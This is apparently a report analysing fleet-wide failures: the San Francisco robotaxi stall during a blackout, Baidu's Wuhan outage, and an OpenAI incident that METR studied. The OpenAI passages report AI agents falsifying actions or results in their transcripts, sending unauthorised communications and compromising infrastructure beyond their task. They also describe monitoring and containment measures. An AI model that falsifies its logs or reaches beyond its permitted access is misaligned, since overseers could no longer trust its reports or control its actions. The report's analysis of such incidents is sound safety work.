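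Field data also lack a controlled comparison. Nobody can repeat the San Francisco blackout with half as many cars or twice as many operators. A company could update half of its fleet and compare the two halves in the next power cut, but the result would be misleading. If the updated cars asked for less help, operators would also answer the other cars sooner, so the two halves could perform similarly even if the update had greatly reduced delays for everyone.

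Public reports are often incomplete or inconsistent. KQED and SFCTA both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because 1,500 cars would be about half of Waymo's national fleet and only part of one city was affected. In January 2026, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

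The state regulator asked how the stalled cars had affected police and fire crews. San Francisco's transport agency was among those that submitted comments, and it conceded that the city's records cannot give a comprehensive view of the effect on emergency response (SFMTA, 2026).

The OpenAI data were far more detailed but incomplete. METR estimates that its roughly 1,300 transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. At least 96 transcripts contained actions or results that agents had falsified, apparently in small trials, so testers who rely on logs have to protect them from the agents under test. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to notice.

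Finally, a system in live use rarely stays the same for long, and a fleet's total distance usually combines several software versions and fleet sizes. At OpenAI, one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack had made serious unauthorised communication more common. OpenAI restricted access to that model after the incident, so METR could study what the agents had done but could not run new experiments to measure how often the same model would do it again.

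### What companies and regulators changed

Waymo sent its whole fleet an update that gives cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. At the hearing KQED covered, the company also said that it had revised its response to outages and improved staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added. In the simple model, the update and better staffing both raise the number of cars that the operators can serve. If the update doubled the driving time between requests to ten minutes, 70 operators could serve 770 cars instead of 420, though a larger fleet could still exceed that limit.

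A smaller fleet is enough to test that limit. In the model, 84 cars with seven operators would face the same average delay as 840 cars with 70. If a staged test added cars but kept all 70 operators available, no backlog would appear until the fleet passed 420 cars. The 84-car test would not reproduce the traffic jams, because these also depend on how many cars share a street.

A California law passed in 2024, before the blackout, requires robotaxi companies from 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The law covers emergency crews' access to operators, so complying with it would not by itself prevent another backlog of requests from cars.

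Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that, after the Wuhan stall, Chinese authorities suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to strengthen safety reviews. Companies, including Baidu's competitors, could not expand their fleets or start new test projects. The suspension limits how many cars a common cause can stop, but it also slows the collection of field data.

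OpenAI announced changes to its research security, monitoring, model training and incident response. Its new security design uses several independent barriers to contain the damage if an agent's run or a shared service is compromised. OpenAI also built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its coding product cut this rate by more than 99%.

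A hundredfold reduction may be too small for very large groups. If one run in 1,000 had caused such a compromise before, one in 100,000 would do so afterwards. The chance of at least one compromise among 20,000 independent runs would still be 18%. One compromise could affect many other runs if they still shared a service.
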